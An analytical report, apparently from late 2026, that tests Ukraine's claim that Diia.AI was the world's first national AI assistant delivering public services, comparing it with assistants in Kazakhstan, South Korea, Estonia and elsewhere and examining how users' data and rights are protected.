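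The corporation, Government for Citizens, had already made this distinction in a news item that appears to date from 28 March 2024. It wrote that the robot "not only advises citizens, but also provides some government services". Ukraine's ministry said almost exactly the same about Diia.AI 17 months later. However, the item's only example was booking a place in the queue at a service centre, which saves a wait but which few people would call a world first.

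The corporation's own list of what the robot can do is shorter than Kenzhegaliyev's. On an undated help page, Government for Citizens names 46 services on which the robot gives advice and 13 for which it can say what documents people need. Together that makes 59, close enough to his 60 to suggest that both were describing the same system. But the page names only six things that callers can actually obtain:

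- a place in the queue at a service centre
- the status of an application
- a list of required documents by text message
- a certificate from the psychiatric service
- a certificate from the drug-treatment service
- a check on one type of registration

Criminal-record certificates and birth registration appear only among the subjects for advice. Either the page is out of date, or Kenzhegaliyev's account, as El.kz reported it, confused services the robot explained with services it provided. The shorter list is probably a better guide than the "ten services", since it is more specific and a caller could check it.

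Even so, the robot could issue two kinds of certificate, one more than Diia.AI could when it opened. Kenzhegaliyev had already given both kinds as examples in April 2025. The robot also served the whole country as part of the call centre's normal operation. According to eGov.kz's *Integrated Call Center 1414*, human operators work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., and the voice robot and a chatbot take over until morning.

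The robot understands speech and responds to it, which makes it AI in the usual sense. Ukraine could object that people mean something else by an AI assistant, since none of the descriptions of the robot mentions a language model. It may recognise a limited set of requests and follow a script for each one, in which case it would fail to help a caller who phrased something unusually. That would make it worse than Diia.AI, but the ministry claimed the first "AI assistant", not the first good one.

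A better objection is that the robot may not deliver the certificate itself. A telephone robot can't put a document on a screen, and neither El.kz nor the corporation explains how it confirms a caller's identity or how the certificate arrives. The service is as complete as Diia.AI's if the robot sends a link by text message, but not if it only takes the request and callers have to collect the paper from an office. According to the help page, people normally collect finished documents from a service centre in person, but the page seems to be describing the centres' work in general. The corporation lists these certificates as results, separately from advice, which makes some form of delivery more likely than not.

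Kazakhstan also had an older national AI assistant, a robot called Kenes. In *Robot Kenes consults citizens on public services*, National Information Technologies, the state company that then ran the contact centre, described Kenes as a test system that could recognise Kazakh, Russian and a mixture of the two. It gave advice on the ten most common subjects, including property tax and criminal-record certificates. The company mentioned Kenes again when the centre turned seven in November 2018, so the assistant was operating almost seven years before Diia.AI.

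Kenes mainly gave advice. The Astana Times described it as a virtual assistant for online consultation, but said people could also apply for a few things through it. The newspaper reported that the centre received 15% fewer calls and requests in the two months after Kenes opened. Kenes is weak evidence against the claim that Diia.AI was the first to deliver services, but it clearly disproves the looser claim that Diia.AI was the first national AI assistant "for public services".

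By August 2026, Kazakhstan also had a newer chat service, eGov GPT, which offered 50 services according to the government's *Kazakhstan Makes 50 Government Services Available Through eGov GPT*. It opened too late to affect whether Diia.AI was first.

### Russia's Gosuslugi and other scripted bots

Older bots on national portals may also have delivered services before Diia.AI. The most obvious candidate is Robot Max, the assistant on Gosuslugi, Russia's national services portal. Gosuslugi requires users to log in and is connected to government databases, so Robot Max had much of what an assistant needs to issue a document.

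The descriptions of Robot Max are too vague to show whether it delivered services itself. In a student conference paper at Moscow State University, Grishina and Kotova (2025) wrote that it gives standardised answers and works with the full range of services on the portal. They also wrote that users can submit applications, obtain medical records and arrange pension payments "thanks to the centralised system". That could mean the robot does these things in the conversation, or only that the portal does. Mironov (2024), a master's student at the same university, wrote that the portal's assistant answered common questions, helped with procedures and helped prepare documents. But his more detailed examples were about finding information and explaining how to fill in forms.

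If Robot Max mainly advised users and opened the right form, it belongs in the same category as Diia.AI's help with criminal-record extracts, which users still have to order themselves. That seems the more likely reading, but neither student paper tested the robot, and both are enthusiastic about the portal.

A Russian regional chatbot did complete transactions. The Government of Tatarstan's *A special chatbot "Gosuslugi of the Republic of Tatarstan" has been launched* (2025) announced on 14 August 2025, 18 days before Diia.AI opened, that people could use a chatbot in the messenger MAX (unrelated to Robot Max) to pay taxes and traffic fines, submit meter readings and book a doctor. Tatarstan is a region, so its chatbot doesn't affect a claim about national assistants. The announcement also doesn't mention AI, and the bot may simply have shown people a menu.

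A simple menu could do all this, so delivering services isn't enough to make an assistant new. By December 2025, the national Gosuslugi bot in MAX let people pay fines and saved the receipt in the chat, according to the Government of Tatarstan's *The Public Services portal is now available in the MAX messenger* (2025). The Diia app agent started letting people pay fines five months later.

### Which version of the claim holds?

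The table lists the systems by the earliest date for which there is some evidence that they were operating. "Strength of evidence" refers to the evidence on whether the system delivered services before September 2025.

| System | Date | National? | Generative AI? | Delivered or advised? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenes, Kazakhstan | 2018 | Yes | No | Mainly advised | Fair: official notice and press |
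| Robot Max, Russia | By 2024 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear; probably advised | Weak: two student papers |
| 1414 voice robot, Kazakhstan | Queue booking by March 2024; certificates by April 2025 | Yes | No sign of it | Delivered at least two kinds of certificate | Fair: official's statement and operator's list, but no test |
| TAMM assistant, Abu Dhabi | October 2024 | No | Yes | Delivered vehicle licence renewals; "many" services from October 2025 | Fair: several official accounts, no independent test |
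| Diella, Albania | January 2025 | Yes | Yes | Advised; delivery uncertain | Weak: ambiguous official figures, sceptical press |
| Tatarstan chatbot, Russia | August 2025 | No | No sign of it | Delivered payments and bookings | Fair: official notice |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Delivered income certificates | Good: daily count and detailed accounts of the process, though all from the ministry and its partners |

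Fedorov's version of the claim, that Diia.AI was the first AI assistant to deliver government services in a chat, is very probably false because TAMM appears to have done so earlier. He could defend it only by showing that TAMM's vehicle licence renewals of October 2024 didn't work as Abu Dhabi described them. The Lviv IT Cluster's version fails for the same reason.

The main version of the claim in the launch notice, which Koval repeated in her op-ed, is that Diia.AI was the first *national* AI assistant to deliver services. Kazakhstan's telephone robot probably makes this false. The doubt is greater here, because nobody has published a test of the robot or explained how its certificates reach callers. But the ministry, which has not mentioned the robot, is claiming a world first, so it should have to explain why a national robot that, according to its operator, provides certificates doesn't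 count.

The claim holds if it means the first national assistant that uses a language model to deliver an official document in a text chat. TAMM isn't national, the Kazakh robot works by telephone and apparently has no language model, and the older bots mostly gave advice. Diella is the only remaining possible counterexample, and whether it counts depends on a digital seal whose meaning is uncertain.

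Being first in this narrower sense is still an achievement. But Kazakhstan's robot also has to identify from speech which service a person wants. How far Diia.AI improved on it therefore depends on how many more requests Gemini interprets correctly, and neither government has published a figure for that.

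## How does Diia.AI compare with what other governments offer now?

As of the end of 2026, people in South Korea and Kazakhstan can get much more done in a chat with their government than people in Ukraine. South Korea's AI National Secretary issues about 100 kinds of certificate, and Kazakhstan's eGov GPT offers about 50 services, while Diia.AI can complete about five. Diia.AI does more than the British and Estonian assistants, which mostly give information. But neither South Korea nor Kazakhstan appears to have published an accuracy figure for its current assistant, so it is hard to tell how often either handles a request correctly.

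### Kazakhstan's eGov GPT

eGov GPT is the AI assistant for eGov, Kazakhstan's platform for online government services. It is separate from the older 1414 telephone robot. In *Digitalization of Kazakhstan* (2026), a notice for the portal's 20th anniversary in April, eGov.kz wrote that AlemGPT, a platform of several AI agents, was in testing and would take users "from request to result". The government launched eGov GPT the same month, so it is probably AlemGPT under a new name.

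Accounts differ on what eGov GPT does when a service is "available" in it. Abuova (2026), in *eGov GPT Expansion Advances Kazakhstan's Digital Government Push*, wrote that the assistant identifies the right service, prepares the application and provides the result. Pokidaev (2026), in *AI E-Government in Kazakhstan Expands Into Jobs and Benefits*, described a less complete process, in which a user might write "I need to register my address" and the assistant finds the procedure, helps prepare the application and guides it through the government's systems.

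Both descriptions may be right for different services. A certificate that is issued automatically can be delivered in the chat, but someone has to print a passport and hand it over. "Available" probably means that a person can at least apply without leaving the chat. Diia.AI doesn't offer that to someone with a damaged house, who has to apply separately.

Usage figures suggest that a fair number of requests to eGov GPT end in a service. Abuova reported that people had used it more than 150,000 times by 11 August. Later that month, the Government of Kazakhstan reported that it had delivered more than 20,000 services, roughly one for every seven or eight uses and about 5,000 a month since the launch. Diia's portal assistant issued around 1,000 certificates a month in its first six months. Ukraine has published no comparable count for the app agent, which has far more users and may well have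 delivered more services than either.

It is unclear whether eGov GPT's 50 services are the ones people need most. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister responsible, said in August they accounted for about 30% of citizens' requests. Two weeks later his deputy, Rostislav Konyashkin, said ten services made up 79–80% of all traffic. If both men were measuring the same thing, eGov GPT must lack several of the most popular services. But Konyashkin had just been discussing visits to public service centres, so he may have meant a different kind of traffic.

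Progress since August has been slow. Kazakhstan's government wants 150 services in the chat by the end of the year. Astana TV's *Жыл соңына дейін eGov GPT арқылы 150-ге жуық қызмет қолжетімді болады* (2026) quoted Madiyev in October as saying there were 51. The count was still about 50 at the end of November, according to Ahn's opinion piece for The Astana Times, *Kazakhstan Should Test eGov GPT in Kazakh and Russian* (2026). To meet the target, the ministry would have to release about 100 services in December, which it could do only if most of them were already built. Ukraine's ministry failed to keep a similar promise about its portal assistant in 2025.

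Kazakhstan has published more about accuracy than Ukraine, but only for earlier assistants. Astana Hub, the country's state-backed technology park, quoted Dmitry Mun, an official, as saying the first agent for government services was 75% accurate. Staff at public service centres were sending it hundreds of questions a day to find its weak points. The article is undated but refers to Madiyev by an older ministerial title, so the figure is probably from 2025.

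Ahn cites newer results from slides that officials showed in December 2025. In manual tests, an assistant called eGov AI answered 84% of 2,475 Kazakh-language questions accurately. A general version scored 86%, but the slides didn't give the number of questions or their language. The Kazakh test was more than twice the size of the sample that Britain's Government Digital Service scored by hand. The rise from 75% could reflect real progress or easier questions.

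Ahn points out that these tests covered only answers, whereas eGov GPT prepares applications. He proposes that native speakers write the same realistic requests in Kazakh and Russian, and that testers follow each request to its outcome. Testers would also try spoken requests and requests that mix the two languages, as many people do. This would show whether a person who asks for a replacement ID card gets one, which can't be learned from scoring answers alone. Ukraine could test Diia.AI the same way.

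The government is also putting eGov GPT into public service centres. It had opened nine redesigned centres by mid-November, and Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov has ordered such centres in every region by the end of the year. A self-service area with terminals takes up 70% of the floor, and consultants work in another 20%. Pokidaev says people will be able to collect finished documents from a parcel locker, including at weekends.

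Koval has argued that voice will help older people use Diia.AI. Terminals with a consultant nearby may help them more, especially if they don't have a smartphone or the assistant misunderstands them. But terminals need buildings and staff, and Madiyev said in October that the government had only just settled the funding for ten more regions.

### South Korea's AI National Secretary

South Korea offers its assistant, the AI National Secretary, through two private apps, Naver, run by the country's leading search company, and KakaoTalk, its dominant messenger. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety opened it as a pilot on 9 March 2026, two months before Diia's app agent.

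Asia Business Daily's *Just Say "Issue My Certificate" on Naver or Kakao App* (2026) gives the example of a man who needs a copy of his resident registration for his bank. He used to visit a community centre or log in to Government24, the state's services portal. Now he asks an assistant for the document in an app he already has and confirms his identity once. The assistant can also search more than 1,200 public sports facilities, meeting rooms and other spaces.

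The process is similar to Diia.AI's. Kakao (2026) says its version uses the company's own language model, Kanana, and a second model that filters harmful content. When someone asks for a certificate, the assistant explains who is eligible, takes the user through the identity check and completes the order. The identity check comes after the request, while Diia.AI users have to log in before they can ask anything.

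Kakao, like Ukraine's ministry, has described a link as a delivered service. In March the company wrote that its assistant handled everything in the booking service "from search to reservation in one step". But users still had to move to a separate service to finish a booking, according to Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'... Kakao Adds Voice Feature*. On 14 May, when Kakao added voice, it announced that they could now complete a booking inside KakaoTalk.

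The newest additions go beyond certificates. In September, Han Jeong-ho (2026) reported in *국민연금도 카톡으로 묻고 신청한다* that KakaoTalk users could check how much they had paid into the national pension and for how many months. From the end of that month, people not required to join the scheme could also enrol voluntarily through the app. The assistant checks whether they qualify, estimates the contribution and submits the application. Diia.AI has nothing comparable, since none of its services commits the user to regular payments.

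South Korea offers much more than Ukraine on paper, but the announcements give no figures for how many people have used the AI National Secretary or how many certificates it has issued. Ukraine has better evidence that people have tried its assistant.

### Why use private apps?

The ministry's main reason is reach, since people don't have to install an app or remember which agency they need. Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops Generative AI Usage Among Koreans* reported on a government survey that confirmed Naver leads in search and KakaoTalk in messaging. Naver and Kakao also adapted their own language models for public services, so the ministry didn't have to build or choose one.

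Ukraine also put its AI agent in an app that millions of people already had, but that app belongs to the state. A government without a popular app of its own would gain more from the Korean approach, though it would need a suitable company to work with. In many countries the dominant messenger is WhatsApp, which belongs to the American company Meta, so using it would create the kind of foreign dependence that South Korea wants to reduce.

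With private apps, citizens may also get different services depending on which company's app they use. Voice and the first pension services arrived in KakaoTalk. From December, the ministry plans to offer two more pension services through other apps, including Woori Bank's. It has to open each service to outside companies in a form they can all connect to, which takes effort but could make the government less dependent on any single app.

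South Korea's government is supporting *AI for Everyone*, a set of free general-purpose assistants that SK Telecom, KT and Kakao plan to launch in December. Kim Hyun-ah and Han Gwang-beom (2026) reported in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* that at least 80% of the models must be Korean. SK Telecom wants its assistant to work by phone call and text message as well as in an app, and to issue certificates through Government24.

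Weeks before launch, the Korean government had not settled how much public data the assistants could use. Lee Gu-soon (2026) reported in *전국민 무료 '모두의 AI' 내달 출시* that public agencies don't want to give private companies general access to their records. Experts also asked whether the company or the agency would be responsible if an assistant submitted the wrong application. The answer is simpler in Ukraine, at least for the user, because the ministry runs both the assistant and the platform. There seems to be demand for the Korean service. In a survey of 1,000 adults under 60 commissioned by Lee's newspaper, 38.6% wanted help finding and applying for public services and support.

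### What AI Government24 found about its users

South Korea also has a state-run assistant, AI Government24, on its own portal. It began as a pilot on the same day as the AI National Secretary. Digital Today reported that the ministry was connecting services from 325 organisations to it. So far it has guided people to the right application page, so it is closer to a search engine than to Diia.AI's income certificate service.

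The ministry published unusually useful results after about three months, which Han Jeong-ho summarised in *말로 민원 신청하고 서류 발급까지* (2026).

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cumulative users | 28.48 million |
| Questions | 30.46 million |
| Keyword searches, as a share of questions | 93% |
| Questions in everyday sentences | 7% |
| Recommendations that led to the application stage | 54.9% |
| Users who left while waiting for an answer | 18.7% |

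The user count equals more than half of South Korea's population, and users asked barely more than one question each on average, so the ministry may have counted many people more than once. Even so, the pilot was very large. The 7% of questions written in everyday sentences comes to about 2.1 million, roughly as many as the messages Diia's portal assistant received in nine months.

The 93% figure suggests that few citizens are waiting for a conversation with the state. Most people typed the name of a document, as they would into a search box. Everyday sentences were somewhat more common among teenagers and younger children, at 10.8%, and among people aged 60 or over, at 8.7%. The ministry thinks this is because these groups know fewer official terms. In one case, a 70-year-old living alone sent a misspelt message, and the assistant recommended care services and jobs for older people. A language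 model may be very useful to someone like that, even if a good search box would be enough for most users.

People who have used a government portal's search box for years will probably keep typing keywords after the ministry adds AI to it, partly out of habit. Diia.AI opens as a chat, which may encourage fuller questions, but Ukraine's ministry hasn't published a breakdown of keyword queries and full questions.

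Many people who knew which document they wanted gave up when an answer took more than six seconds, while those looking for benefits were more patient. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in its pilots, which could be acceptable for advice but too slow for someone who wants a certificate.

The 54.9% is a better measure than a satisfaction score because it records what people did next. But it covers only the start of an application, and a person may reach the form, discover that they don't qualify and leave. To show how often the assistant helped, the ministry would have to count completed applications and check the assistant's advice.

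The next version of AI Government24 should process requests itself. Choi (2026), in *등본 줘" 말 한마디면 끝*, reported that an AI agent would start doing this around the end of the year, beginning with popular documents such as resident registration certificates and land records. Users will confirm their identity but won't have to fill in a form. The service would then match what Diia.AI has done with income certificates since September 2025.

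South Korea would also have several assistants that can issue some of the same documents. The government plans to combine Government24, its notification service and its benefit alerts into one AI National Secretary from 2027 (Park, 2026, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담*). Ukraine has a smaller problem with overlapping assistants, with one chat on the portal and another in the app.

### Estonia's Bürokratt

Estonia is one of the best-known digital states, yet its assistant, Bürokratt, mostly gives information. Bürokratt is developed by the country's Information System Authority (RIA). RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in June 2026, says that the assistant helps people learn about public services and directs them to a member of staff when it cannot help.

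Bürokratt is a network of chatbots on different organisations' websites. By October 2025, 18 organisations were using it, including the tax board, the health insurance fund and the police. The software is free and open source. Apolitical puts hosting at about €150 a month for each institution, which would come to about €32,000 a year for all 18. That excludes charges for language models and the work of collecting and cleaning the information that the chatbots use.

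This design makes it cheap for an agency to join but slows the move to delivering services. Ukraine's ministry could connect Diia.AI to services that already ran on one platform. In Estonia, RIA has to persuade separate institutions to take part, and each has to prepare its own data. According to Apolitical, the programme's staff call this one of their main difficulties, and not every institution is ready. Kazakhstan has instead told central agencies to stop building their own AI agents for citizens unless they connect them to eGov GPT.

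Bürokratt dates from 2021, before today's language models, and staff had to train its first chatbots on fixed questions and answers. RIA is now replacing those chatbots with language models that search sources chosen by each institution. RIA's electronic identity service was the first to switch. RIA says the answers are better and need less upkeep, but there are few published results to confirm this.

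Estonia seems to want more rules in place before its assistants act for people. In *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt*, Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, told Thian that every AI project with state funding must assess its effect on data protection and check its security and data quality. He said the government was also working to make developers explain what their systems are for and how they monitor them. RIA's newer project, Aruait, or "reason reserve", is preparing the regulations and technology for autonomous assistants across the public sector.

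Caution is only part of the explanation, because Estonia planned to move faster. The government's plan on Bürokratt's website was to build a shared knowledge base and a system for passing questions between agencies' chatbots in 2025, then turn to personalised agents from 2026. These would eventually file applications and make bookings. But in June, RIA was still writing about autonomous assistants as something for "the future". Estonians may also need them less, since they can already do so much online.

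Estonia's longer-term plan is more ambitious than Ukraine's in one respect, which is that Bürokratt would work with assistants in other countries, beginning with Finland's AuroraAI. In the Estonian government's example, a pregnant Estonian woman in Finland could use Bürokratt to arrange transport to hospital. A similar system could be valuable to Ukraine, which has millions of citizens abroad, but both foreign and Ukrainian agencies would have to cooperate.

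### Who offers proactive services?

Ukraine is catching up with South Korea and Kazakhstan in building a state that acts before people ask, although Koval presents it as a pioneer. South Korea's notification service, also called National Secretary, is separate from the AI assistant. It has 19 million users and sends 130 kinds of notice, according to Han Jeong-ho's *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서* (2026). These include reminders to renew a customs number, warnings about unsafe food and the results of workplace injury claims. Diia does something similar on a smaller scale with its messages about traffic fines.

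South Korea also runs a Benefits Notifier, which tells people about support they might be able to claim. The ministry planned for it to cover about 7,500 benefits by 2026. Kazakhstan has had its Digital Family Card since 2022. Its government uses agencies' records to identify people who may qualify for help and contacts them, which is close to what Ferchuk has promised for Diia by the end of December.

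Kazakhstan is now trying the same approach with jobs. In July officials sent 39,000 messages to potential jobseekers in the Pavlodar region, and 962 of the recipients (about 2.5%) later found work. Pokidaev rightly notes that the figures don't show how many found a job because of the message. The ministry could find out by delaying the messages to a random group and comparing how many people in each group found work.

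Systems that notify people about benefits they may qualify for mainly require good records and a way to contact people. AI may help match a person to a benefit or explain it clearly, but South Korea and Kazakhstan were sending proactive notices before they launched their current assistants. Ukraine's planned service would be useful to Ukrainians, but it would not put the country ahead of those countries.

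### Comparing the designs

The table covers what people can complete in the conversation, leaving out services elsewhere on the same platform.

| Assistant | What people can complete | Where they use it | Model | Published evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | About five services | State app and portal | Google's Gemini | User counts and a satisfaction score, but no error rate |
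| eGov GPT, Kazakhstan | About 50 services, some perhaps only as far as applying | State app and terminals in service centres | Several, including the national model AlemLLM | Use and delivery counts; accuracy only for earlier assistants |
| AI National Secretary, South Korea | About 100 kinds of certificate, facility bookings, some pension services | KakaoTalk and Naver | The companies' own | No results in the launch and update notices |
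| AI Government24, South Korea | None as of June; certificates planned from the end of the year | State portal | Generative AI, supplier unconfirmed | Detailed figures on behaviour, but no accuracy rate |
| Bürokratt, Estonia | Mostly information | Websites of 18 organisations | Older trained chatbots and newer language models | Few results |
| TAMM, Abu Dhabi | Vehicle licence renewal and "many" other services | The emirate's app | Generative AI, supplier unconfirmed | Case counts, but no error rate |
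| Diella, Albania | Uncertain | State portal | OpenAI's, through Microsoft | Interaction counts |
| GOV.UK Chat, UK | None | State app | Generative AI, supplier unconfirmed | Accuracy, response time, satisfaction and resistance to attacks |

The number of services is only a rough guide to how much work each government has done. South Korea's 100 certificates seem to follow the same steps, in which the user asks, confirms their identity and receives a document. Its 1,200 facilities all come through one booking platform. Connecting those two systems may have been easier than connecting 50 unrelated services in Kazakhstan. The number still matters to citizens, because each person needs a particular document, however the ministry connected it.

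Britain has the best evidence of accuracy but doesn't deliver any services in the chat, while South Korea made 100 kinds of certificate available without publishing an accuracy rate. Both choices can make sense. Wide coverage is fairly safe when mistakes are obvious and do little harm, and a wrong certificate is easier to notice and replace than wrong advice about a visa.

The risk is greater with services such as joining a pension scheme, where a misunderstanding could cost someone money every month. The Korean assistant reduces this risk by estimating the contribution before the person applies. Pokidaev similarly distinguishes between a chatbot that suggests the wrong service and a system that wrongly decides who qualifies for a benefit. Kazakhstan plans to have AI draft decisions on social assistance but leave the final decision to local officials.

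By this reasoning, Ukraine could add many more certificates to Diia.AI before its error rate is as low as Britain's. The developers have named old registers and security among their main difficulties, and these are probably holding Diia.AI back more than doubts about Gemini's accuracy. Diia.AI also already gives advice on grants and benefits, which should meet a higher standard than issuing certificates.

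The assistants also differ in whose models they use. Kazakhstan's can use several language models, including AlemLLM, so the ministry may be able to replace one without rebuilding everything. South Korea gets its models from domestic companies. Ukraine depends on Google for now, but this has let it launch without waiting for a national model. A government that wanted a working assistant quickly would find Ukraine's approach easier to copy than South Korea's, because buying access to Gemini is easier than creating a domestic company like Kakao or Naver.

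## How are users' data and rights protected?

Diia.AI's design protects its users better than Ukrainian law does. The design keeps official records, such as a person's income, away from Google's model, although details that people type or say may still reach the model. The law gives people rights over their data, but the official who enforces it can't fine anyone. When the assistant launched in the app, the ministry had not published a way to appeal against the assistant's mistakes.

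Koval says that adaptive regulation, her third pillar, lets Ukraine innovate "with full respect for human rights", but her evidence mostly concerns private companies.

### The White Paper and the companies

The White Paper that Koval cites, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), is a plan for regulating AI and contains no binding rules. The ministry calls this consultation version "analytical material" and notes that it isn't a formal policy document. Under the plan, the ministry first provides voluntary tools, including a regulatory sandbox, codes of conduct and a method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, and parliament then adopts a law modelled on the EU's AI Act. According to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, Ukraine would also set up a supervisory body for AI before joining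 the EU.

In his foreword, Fedorov promised no mandatory regulation for two to three years, a period that ends between June 2026 and June 2027. The ministry reasonably argues that waiting gives companies time to prepare and lets Ukraine avoid writing rules it would have to replace on joining the EU.

But the ministry also argues in the White Paper that protecting people from discrimination and fraud by AI requires binding law, which it leaves to the second stage. One of its examples of a dangerous use is an automated decision on whether to grant someone state aid. By the ministry's own reasoning, the protection of human rights is unfinished, and "full respect" is too strong. In a Kantar survey that the ministry cites, 45% of Ukrainian respondents wanted such a law, 14% opposed it and 41% were undecided.

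Companies in the sandbox have their products audited for bias and privacy before release, according to Koval. She names 14 members of the companies' self-regulatory organisation for ethical AI, including MacPaw and SoftServe. Google, Kitsoft and ElevenLabs, which supplied the main parts of Diia.AI, are not among the 14, though her list may be incomplete.

An audit before release would have been useful for Diia.AI. The ministry could put its own assistant through the process it recommends to companies and publish the result. Koval doesn't say whether it has done so.

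| Rule or body | Whom it covers | Binding? | Does it cover Diia.AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Paper, 2024 | Mainly companies preparing for a future law | No | Only as general policy |
| Regulatory sandbox | Companies that choose to take part | No general duty to join | Not by default |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Its member companies | Only on members, if at all | No |
| Recommendations on assistants and agents, 2026 | Public and private sectors | No | Yes, by name |
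| Personal data protection act, 2010 | Public bodies and companies that handle personal data | Yes | Yes |

### The ministry's own standard

The recommendations are the most useful of these for judging Diia.AI, because the ministry wrote them for public bodies as well as companies. It published *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* ("From AI assistants to AI agents") in April 2026, a month before the app agent opened. The 17 authors include Denys Korovin, the ministry's AI product manager, and an outside specialist, Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at the Ukrainian digital-rights group Digital Security Lab.

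The paper places Diia.AI at level III on a scale of AI autonomy that runs from level 0 (none) to level V (full). At level III, a system acts within set rules while a person monitors it and can step in. The operator should have alerts, a record of what the agent did and a way to stop it. Someone should also confirm any action that can't be undone. The traffic-fine service meets the confirmation requirement because the driver decides whether to pay.

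Before launching an agent, an organisation should establish its legal basis for using personal data and give people a privacy notice. The notice should disclose any outside models and data transfers to other companies. The organisation should also limit how long it keeps conversations, prepare for data leaks, and explain how people can reach a human operator to exercise their rights.

Diia.AI publicly meets some of these conditions. The ministry has named Google as the supplier of the model, and users consent before they start. But Digital State UA's account of the architecture doesn't cover how long Diia keeps a chat, which staff can read it or how a user can have it deleted. A person who has just told the assistant about their debts or divorce would look for these details first in a privacy notice.

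The paper recommends a minimum age, a safer mode and extra filters for systems that minors may use. Koval measures Diia's reach among citizens over 14, so some people with the app are probably under 18.

The ministry says in *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026), its notice about the recommendations, that it follows these approaches in its own work. It could show this by publishing the risk assessment for Diia.AI, without any details that would help attackers.

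### Does personal data reach the model?

European partners and security experts thought the worst outcome would be for Ukrainians' data to enter a language model and stay there permanently, dev.ua reported after a talk by Bornyakov. He said the ministry could not have launched the product without software that encodes the data first. Digital State UA makes a stronger claim, that personal data is "never transferred" to the model.

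The promise is credible for register data because Gemini can order a certificate without receiving its contents, but it is harder to keep for what users write.

Software can find a tax number fairly easily because it has a fixed length. Ukrainian names are harder to find because their endings change with grammatical case, people misspell them, and some are also ordinary words. A gateway that catches 99% of names would still miss 10,000 in every million. The ministry hasn't published the gateway's actual detection rate.

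Users also write about other people. Someone asking how to get a disability payment for a neighbour might include the neighbour's name and diagnosis. The user has consented to the use of their own data, but the neighbour hasn't consented to the use of these details.

A message can also identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a man writes that he is the mayor of a frontline town, lost a leg last winter and wants to open a bakery. Even if the gateway deletes the name of the town, anyone who reads local news might recognise him. If it also deleted his injury and job, the assistant couldn't suggest grants for disabled people. Stricter filtering therefore limits how personal the advice can be.

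The encoding that Bornyakov described also doesn't make people anonymous, since the ministry's system can reverse it. Google presumably can't reverse it, so encoding lowers the risk considerably. But the rest of the message goes to Google, an outside company, and neither Bornyakov nor Digital State UA explained what Google may keep or for how long.

Voice input weakens the promise further if ElevenLabs converts speech to text on its own servers, because the company then receives the user's unfiltered words and a recording of their voice, which can itself identify them. People with impaired sight, whom Koval expects voice to help most, would then give up more privacy than people who type. The ministry could settle the matter by saying where speech is processed and whether anyone keeps the recordings.

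Koval told WIRED Greece that Diia does not collect or store citizens' personal data on its servers. When someone opens a document, she said, the app sends a single secure request to the register, shows the answer and keeps no copy. That describes how the app handles documents, but chats are different. The ministry says it trains the assistant on users' feedback, and it is hard to learn from a "dislike" without keeping the answer that the person disliked. The portal also places finished certificates in users' accounts, so it must store at least some personal data or be able to retrieve it again.

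*The State Learned to Listen*, published by razomua.media, reported that the ministry described Diia.AI as running on protected infrastructure and meeting the portal's data-protection standards, but had announced no independent audit. The ministry's assurance would be more credible if someone else had tested it. An auditor could do this with a simple test, sending several thousand messages about invented people and recording what leaves the gateway.

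### The data protection act

Ukraine's main data protection law, the 2010 act on personal data protection, already applies to the ministry, whatever happens to AI regulation. Organisations need a legal basis and a clear purpose for handling someone's data, and may not collect more than that purpose requires. People can demand the correction or deletion of data that is inaccurate or unlawfully handled. The ministry's White Paper adds that people already have a right to protection from automated decisions that have legal consequences for them.

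That right matters little for an income certificate, because Gemini doesn't decide what anyone earned. It would matter much more if a future version of Diia.AI decided who qualified for a benefit. The planned proactive service falls between these cases, because suggesting a benefit is not a legal decision, but leaving someone out could have the same effect as refusing them.

The act is old and was modeled on a 1995 EU directive that the EU has since replaced. Parliament approved a new version, bill 8153, at first reading in November 2024, and Ombudsman Dmytro Lubinets welcomed the vote. In December 2025, the Verkhovna Rada human rights committee (2025) was still discussing preparations for the second reading. By June 2026, officials were revising the text again.

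According to SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026), the bill would require organisations to report data breaches to the supervisory authority within 72 hours and government bodies to have data protection officers. It would also let people claim compensation for violations. SUD.UA lists protection from automated decisions as a new right, but the White Paper treats it as existing law, so the bill probably spells it out in more detail.

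The Cabinet sets the rules for Diia and first adopted a regulation for the portal in December 2019, long before the AI assistant existed. In June 2026 it also allowed AI on the software platform used by staff at administrative service centres, according to dev.ua's *Artificial intelligence will speed up the work of ASCs*. This decision doesn't cover Diia.AI. A draft of the resolution added "the use of artificial intelligence technologies" to the platform's regulation. That phrase permits officials to use AI but doesn't specify how accurate it must be or what they should do when it fails.

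### Who enforces it?

Ukraine has no independent data protection regulator. The parliamentary ombudsman oversees data protection and also handles every other kind of human rights complaint. A coalition of civil society groups criticised this arrangement in a report on Ukraine's progress towards EU membership, which the human rights organisation ZMINA summarised in *Ukraine lacks independent regulator for personal data protection, shadow report concludes* (2026). The ombudsman can inspect organisations and order them to fix violations, but only a court can impose a penalty, and the courts are overloaded.

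In 2025 the ombudsman's office received 2,262 submissions about personal data, of which 1,422 alleged unlawful handling. It carried out 98 inspections and issued 75 orders. It started no administrative cases, though investigators registered 35 possible crimes based on material it sent them. ZMINA doesn't break the complaints down by organisation, so its figures don't show whether many of them concerned Diia.

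The ombudsman's office largely accepts the criticism. Yulia Derkachenko, its representative for information rights, said at a conference in May that supervision was "not a natural" role for the ombudsman, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026).

For Diia.AI, the lack of fines may matter less than the coalition suggests. Fining a ministry mostly moves public money between accounts, whereas an order to change the gateway or delete stored chats would help users directly, and the ombudsman can already issue orders. Finding qualified inspectors is the harder problem. Avdieieva asked at the same conference where Ukraine would find people who understand both European law and how data systems work. An inspector without that knowledge would have to trust the ministry's description of the gateway.

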